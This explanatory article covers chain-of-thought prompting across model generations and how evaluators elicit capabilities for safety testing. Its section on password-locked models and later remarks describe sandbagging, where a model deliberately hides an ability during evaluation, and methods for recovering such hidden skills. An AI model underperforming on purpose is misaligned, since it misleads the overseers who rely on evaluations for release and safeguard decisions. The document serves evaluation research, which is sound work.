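Commonsense questions gave mixed results. On CommonsenseQA, text-davinci-002 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with worked examples, and code-davinci-002 fell from 82.3% to 77.9%. A typical question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the answer is "populated areas". The answer depends on a single association, and writing out an argument can lead the model to another plausible option.

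By contrast, step-by-step prompting raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 69.6% to 82.4% on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible. In one sentence, the soccer player João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football championship. To reject it, the model has to recall which sport he plays and which sport the championship belongs to, then compare the two. Writing down both facts first makes the comparison easy.

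Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and direct answers improve little as the model gets larger. They drew these conditions from the same results the conditions were meant to explain, so the conditions needed testing on other tasks.

### A survey of 110 papers

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran that test on a large scale. They searched all 4,642 papers from three AI conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper had tried several prompts of one kind, the researchers used the best one.

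Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking coin flips or sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it. Sprague and colleagues didn't count this 0.7-point gain as a success for step-by-step prompting, because writing out steps uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount.

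Researchers tend to publish results on tasks where their method works, which could inflate these averages. But Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The table gives average accuracies for prompts without worked examples.

| Kind of task | Direct answering | With steps | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
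| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Soft reasoning here means questions in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference, such as solving a short murder mystery. The gain on knowledge tests comes largely from the math questions in them. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Looking for an equals sign is a crude way to identify math questions, because the result depends partly on what the model wrote.

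In the last three categories of the table, where gains were smaller, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a statistically significant benefit after a strict correction for running many tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor. Ten of the 14 models also gained on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step yes-or-no questions.

To find out why math benefits so much, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For GSM8K, a model first wrote its plan as a Python program. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model answered directly, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. Having a plan accounted for only part of the gain over direct answering. Working through the plan added much more, and the interpreter usually did better still. Written steps therefore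 seem to help mainly by letting the model carry out calculations and keep track of the results, which most commonsense questions don't require.

By this time, models also no longer had to be large to gain from step-by-step prompting. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 16.0% to 47.8% on the math tests, although the older Llama 2 7B rose only from 9.3% to 17.2%.

In these experiments, the direct-answer prompts told the models to answer immediately, so the results compare writing steps with not writing them. They don't measure how much a user gains by asking for steps, because by 2024 models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when a problem called for it, as Sprague and colleagues note.

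### Asking newer models for steps

Pushkin and colleagues measured how much asking for step-by-step reasoning improves scores on GSM8K. They first gave three models from 2024 each question with no instructions on how to answer, then tried "Let's think step by step", and then tried worked examples from the GSM8K training set. For worked examples, the table gives each model's best score across the different numbers of examples. It also includes text-davinci-002's earlier scores for comparison.

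| Model | Question only | With the phrase | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The phrase added 30 points for text-davinci-002, 14 for Llama and only about 2 for the other two. In 2022 the bare-question prompt also included a cue to answer immediately, which accounts for some of the contrast. Llama's larger gain fits its behavior on one problem the researchers show, where it gave a wrong answer first and then produced a justification for it. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got it right.

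Worked examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. The examples were in the terse style of GSM8K's paid writers, and Pushkin and colleagues think imitating this style distracted the model from the problem. When they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples instead, accuracy stayed between 81.6% and 85.5%, so the style seems to be the cause. Worked examples lowered Qwen's accuracy by only one point, which is too little to support a general claim that they do harm.

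Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on both GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Adding eight worked examples gave strong recent models no consistent improvement, even when the researchers used methods designed to select good examples. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, didn't reliably help either. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained significantly from worked examples.

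Both groups found that worked examples can appear to help because of how a program finds the answer in a model's output. In one of Pushkin and colleagues' setups, the program looked for a special mark that GSM8K's own solutions put before the answer. Qwen scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen because the extra examples taught it to use the mark. When the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

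Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples, but "ignore" seems too strong. In one experiment, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely affected the largest model. However, eight examples changed Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to GSM8K problems, even though they didn't make them better on average. The model got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 with them, and only 91 problems were in both groups.

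Requests for steps seem to add even less to reasoning models. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) report that a 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues found minimal benefit. They ran a similar test themselves, giving 39 olympiad-level problems to Grok-4.1 at four temperatures. With its reasoning mode on, the model was correct in 87 of 156 attempts with a plain prompt and 85 of 156 with "Solve this step by step."

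Salah and Muneer emphasize that the better prompt depended on the temperature, but chance could easily explain this, because the prompts differed by only two or three problems out of 39, in single runs. Across both prompts, Grok-4.1 succeeded in 7% of attempts with its reasoning mode off and 55% with it on, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

Results on writing code are similar for some models but not all. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared older and newer models on 218 Python tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and some lowered its performance, while the Qwen models still gained substantially from examples. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that two small GPT-5 models consistently wrote worse code when the prompt asked them to reason first.

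Prompting for steps still makes a large difference in some cases. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial reasoning test. Several other models did worse with the prompt, partly because the test required answers in a strict data format and the reasoning left too little room for them. On the hardest level, Mistral-7B produced validly formatted output 70.4% of the time without the prompt and 7.3% with it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that step-by-step prompts significantly helped models on a difficult test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, provided their reasoning mode was off. These models could evidently reason usefully but didn't always do so unprompted.

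### From a phrase to a setting

The phrase probably has less effect now because training already teaches models to do what it used to make them do. Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that recent models were trained on so many step-by-step solutions that they no longer need to be shown one. This fits the findings that older models still benefit and that Mathstral, which had special training in mathematics, gains less from the phrase than Llama does.

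Reinforcement learning then made the reasoning much longer. OpenAI's o1 models of 2024 learned to try different strategies and identify their own mistakes before answering. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that in late 2026 the strongest open models reason by default and providers let customers choose the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's setting runs from "none" to "max", and customers pay for reasoning tokens as output tokens.

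Longer reasoning also helps on problems much harder than school math. *Exstill* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 scores higher on competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science when it is allowed to reason for longer.

Trained reasoning also helps on some tasks where prompted steps did little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on factual questions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, GPT-5's score rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions, using an average of 477 reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, where a question may need several facts, its score rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with 675 tokens.

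Higher accuracy on factual questions doesn't always make a model more trustworthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but the share of its answers that were hallucinations also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. It was probably attempting more questions instead of declining to answer.

Elsewhere, the pattern from 2022 still holds. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, logic and strategic games, but did little for simple factual and general knowledge questions. Reasoning can also make a model worse at tasks it already does well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual letters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and left Gemma4-31B's results almost unchanged.

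The cost can be high for a small gain:

- In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 2 points and took 3, 5 and 21 times as long.
- In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), reasoning took more than 10 times as long for some models and raised the number of tokens up to 21-fold. Average performance improved only moderately, so the researchers left reasoning off for most of their tests.

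Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examined three Qwen3 models that can switch between reasoning and answering directly. When prompted not to think, the models still included some reasoning in 92% to 100% of their responses on sets of difficult math and science questions. Comparisons between the two modes may therefore understate how much written steps help.

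## What do the results mean for testing what an AI system can do?

If a model didn't memorize the answers or find a shortcut, a good score shows that it can do the task under the conditions of the test. Its score is only a lower bound on what it can do, because a model that does poorly with one method of testing may do better with another.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. By their definition, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary, for example, isn't a reasonable test of translation. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

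Poor scores are still evidence, and how much they are worth depends on the method. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has an ability with probability *p*, and that the test would reveal it with probability *q* if it were there. If the test never gives a high score without the ability, then after a low score

P(able | low score) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If *p* is 50%, a low score on a test that would detect the ability 90% of the time (*q* = 90%) lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 9%. If the test would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The score gives no information about *q*.

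### An alarm set at 30%

To decide whether a model is safe to release, AI developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. If grade-school math were one of these abilities, a developer might require extra safeguards for any model that scored 30% or more on GSM8K. Text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% with eight answer-only examples and 46.9% with eight worked examples. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have cleared the model without those safeguards, even though anyone could raise its score well above the threshold by rewriting the examples.

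Testing on more problems wouldn't have helped. With GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error of the 15.6% accuracy is 1.0 point, so the threshold was more than 14 standard errors away. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which problems were chosen, but not for the choice of prompting method, which mattered far more here.

An evaluator could not have corrected a direct-answer score by adding a fixed number of points for written steps, because the effect varied by benchmark and model. Adding written steps to the examples raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 31.3 points on GSM8K but only 3.2 on SVAMP, and it lowered the much smaller text-curie-001's accuracy on GSM8K from 4.0% to 2.4%. Both models had low direct-answer scores on GSM8K, and an evaluator could have learned only by trying the other prompt that these scores were a fair guide to text-curie-001's ability but not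 to text-davinci-002's.

### How much training is a prompt worth?

Ten points on one test may be a much bigger improvement than ten points on another. To compare techniques across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without the technique. The calculation goes as follows:

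1. Measure a model's score without the technique, and call its training compute *C*.
2. Measure the same model's score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a similar model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the compute-equivalent gain is 540/62, or about 9.

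The table gives some of the estimates, along with the extra computation each technique needs whenever the model answers a question.

| Technique | Kind of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Few-shot prompting | Everyday physics | About 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K and MAWPS | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
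| Chain-of-thought prompting | Joining last letters of words | Over 67 | Up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | Over 26 | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Facts, math and dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, at least on the tests where they worked. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer therefore can't assume that only companies able to train a large model can make one more capable.

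The individual numbers are much less reliable than the general finding. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took scores from papers whose writers had reason to choose tests that made their results look good. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM was also undertrained for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful and the prompt look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting with more recent models, they found smaller gains.

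The measure also breaks down on tests where more compute hardly helps. If a score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(Δ/*b*)

A ten-point improvement is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in scale if accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase, but the same improvement is equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase if accuracy rises only 2 points. On MATH, where accuracy had risen very slowly with model size, this kind of trend line gave a factor of 1.2 million for the fine-tuning and voting used in Google's Minerva. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. Cobbe and colleagues used a similar trend line to extrapolate to 10¹⁶ parameters.

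METR (2024), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measured the effect of such improvements. It tested agents, programs that let a model act repeatedly with tools, on 195 tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. A basic agent succeeded 5% of the time with GPT-4 before OpenAI's fine-tuning and 30% of the time with OpenAI's June 2023 version. That gain was about as large as the gain from moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised success to 38%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

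METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently. That fits the later finding that "Let's think step by step" adds little to models already trained to reason in steps. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned GPT-4, so the 5% is probably too low. METR also had no access to the model's weights. Evaluators can also accidentally lower a model's performance. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

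### Hiding a skill to see who finds it

In all these studies, nobody knows the model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it the best method has found. One way to address this is to hide a known skill in a model and then try to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A model's score with the password shows what it can do. They then tried to reach that score without the password, on tasks that included writing code and solving MATH problems.

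Fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered skill in the others. Such small amounts of training are unlikely to have taught the skill from scratch, so these recoveries are much better evidence that the model already had it than success after fine-tuning on thousands of problems would be.

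The method was less reliable without good solutions to learn from. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions recovered only part of the skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens evaluations in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognize right answers, and it often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward. Both problems could arise with a model whose abilities exceed those of the people testing it.

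This experiment tested training rather than prompting, and the researchers said their models were poorly suited to judging prompts because they had made no special effort to stop prompts from unlocking the models. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reports that writing the opening of the model's response for it partly recovers a locked skill, with no training or examples. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) finds that both prompts and further training easily open simple locks, so success on them may be due more to the weakness of the lock than to the strength of the method.

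Prompting alone is therefore a reasonable way to show that a model has an ability but a weak way to show that it doesn't, especially if the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a few good examples is a useful second check. Even the success rate that Greenblatt and colleagues got with fine-tuning is probably too high an estimate of *q* for real models, because they had trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover.

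Fine-tuning, like a prompt, can make a model seem less capable than it is. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model did far worse on GSM8K after training on bare answers than after training on full solutions. An evaluator who fine-tuned on bare answers would have made the same mistake as one who used an answer-only prompt, at greater expense.

### What evaluators do, and what the rules require

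In March 2024, METR also published example guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities before judging it. The aim is to estimate what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, since users will try many prompts and someone might steal the weights and fine-tune them. The evaluator improves the setup on development tasks, then tests the model on separate tasks. How the evaluator treats a failure depends on its cause.

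| Cause of failure | METR's example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works everywhere | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it even on the test tasks, or counts the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, then lets test failures stand |
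| Tradeoff: the fix helps here but may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Chooses either treatment |

METR's categories of spurious failure and tradeoff are not cleanly separated. GPT-3's tendency to answer too soon resembles a spurious failure because one sentence corrected it, but it was strictly a tradeoff because written steps lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on some commonsense questions. METR acknowledged that it hadn't tested the categories experimentally or completed a full evaluation this way, and it described the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

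The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, summarizes its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the development work. They are also supposed to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought reasoning, and to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

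In the European Union, elicitation is now part of how developers can show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and companies may show by other means that they meet the AI Act. Those that sign make several commitments about testing:

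- They use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to limit both missed abilities and sandbagging.
- They put in at least as much elicitation effort as the relevant malicious users could, and give the model the tools it will have in normal use.
- They give their testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

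Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Under the reporting rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a marking error affected 10% of a model's answers, five random samples would include an affected answer only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

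The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Requiring evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods can't ensure that they find abilities that only unpublished methods would reveal. Before January 2022, the usual few-shot prompt for GPT-3 contained answers without steps, so an evaluator could have followed standard practice and still missed most of what the model could do on GSM8K. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to update their reports when testing methods improve materially, or when changes such as new tools or more computation per answer make a model more capable.

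What developers disclose varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight of them in November 2025:

- Anthropic reported giving its model five attempts on some virology questions, revising prompts after studying failures, and testing versions without the usual refusals.
- OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts on cybersecurity challenges, but didn't specify which evaluations used some of its other techniques.
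- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts on cybersecurity tests.
- For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the comparison found no mention of elicitation effort.

The last five may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't give much weight to a low score without knowing how hard the developer tried. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest developers' recent system cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests, contained very little information about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others that they didn't report.

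### When testers try too hard

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high for the question being asked. Text-davinci-002 reached 72.6% on GSM8K using eight long worked examples and a vote over 50 answers, which few people typing in a math problem would have used. That score is relevant to what a determined and skilled user could achieve, but it is a poor prediction of the accuracy most people would have seen.

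Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds has a similar effect. The resulting score is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can see at once whether an attack worked, but it is badly misleading about how well the model would serve a patient who asks a medical question once and can't check the answer.

Picking the best of many prompts by their scores on the test itself inflates the result, as with the phrases on MultiArith, and the effect is larger on small tests. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a safety test, whatever the prompt. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, the expected result is about 31%, enough to cross a 30% alarm threshold by luck alone. With as many tasks as GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the expected best score would be only about 22%. Tests of dangerous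 abilities often have few tasks because each takes a lot of work to build, so their evaluators especially need separate development tasks for choosing the prompt.

Bugs and memorized solutions can inflate scores too. METR recommends leaving out a task if there is specific evidence that the model memorized it, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution. A high score alone isn't enough evidence of memorization. METR is also stricter about discarding successes than failures, because a developer who wants a low score could dismiss every success as a fluke.

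False alarms can keep a useful model from people who would benefit from it. The usual temptation is to make a model look more capable in commercial tests and less dangerous in safety tests. Evaluators would help with both problems by publishing two scores, one for ordinary use and one for the best method they could find, and explaining how they obtained each.

### What to report

An accuracy means little without the conditions behind it. Earlier experiments give an idea of how far each condition can move a score.

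| What to state | An example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | With worked examples, davinci scored 44.3% on MultiArith and text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% |
| Full prompt, including the request for the answer | Two closing cues gave 12.7% and 54.3% on StrategyQA |
| Solved examples and their order | Correcting one faulty example raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.8% to 68.6% |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | Voting over 40 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.1% to 78.0% |
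| Token limit | GPT-3's 5.2% on MATH came with a limit of 20 tokens, too few for any real working |
| Tools | On GSM8K problems with large numbers, running programs raised accuracy from 23.1% to 61.2% |
| How a program finds the answer | The same Qwen solutions scored 3.0% or 86.9% on GSM8K |
| Number of prompts tried, and on which problems | On MultiArith, the best encouraging phrase scored 78.7% and the average one 67.0% |

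The number of prompts tried is the easiest of these to leave out, and nobody can work it out afterward. Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plan before they start, as researchers do for clinical trials, and then explain any changes. This should make it harder to run many tests and publish only the convenient ones.

Evaluators can't fully plan elicitation in advance, because they learn what to try by watching the model fail. But they can still register which tasks they will use for development, how much time and computation they will spend, and what will make them stop. They should also publish the model's full outputs where this is safe, so that other people can mark the answers again even after the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002.

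### When to stop looking

If the model passes the alarm threshold on fresh test tasks and the successes are genuine, the evaluator can stop testing, because a higher score wouldn't change the decision. The decision is harder when the score stays low.

Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator stops working on the development tasks after dealing with every spurious failure and every other major kind of failure. They can also stop after fixing the five most important causes of failure, if doing so only reveals new ones. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out every possibility, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works. It suggests asking another team to try, and testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

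Evaluators should try methods that work in different ways, such as written steps, repeated sampling, tools and a little fine-tuning, before they take a plateau in a model's score as evidence of its limit. On MultiArith, adding more answer-only examples barely changed text-davinci-002's accuracy, but examples with written steps nearly tripled it.

Even a thorough search can't find methods that nobody has invented yet, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means acting at a lower score than the one considered dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks. In the GSM8K example, lowering the score that triggers action from 30% to 15% would have been just enough to flag text-davinci-002's 15.6%. It would not have flagged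 the 10.4% from the zero-shot prompt, so a buffer can't fully replace better elicitation.

A conclusion that a model is safe can also become outdated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that better fine-tuning and agent programs could make a model much more dangerous after its release, and recommends that developers forecast such improvements and keep testing for them. If the alarm threshold had been 50% accuracy on GSM8K, text-davinci-002 would have been judged safe with the original worked examples, which gave 46.9%. Before the end of 2022, longer examples raised its accuracy to 55.4%, with the same weights and one attempt per problem.
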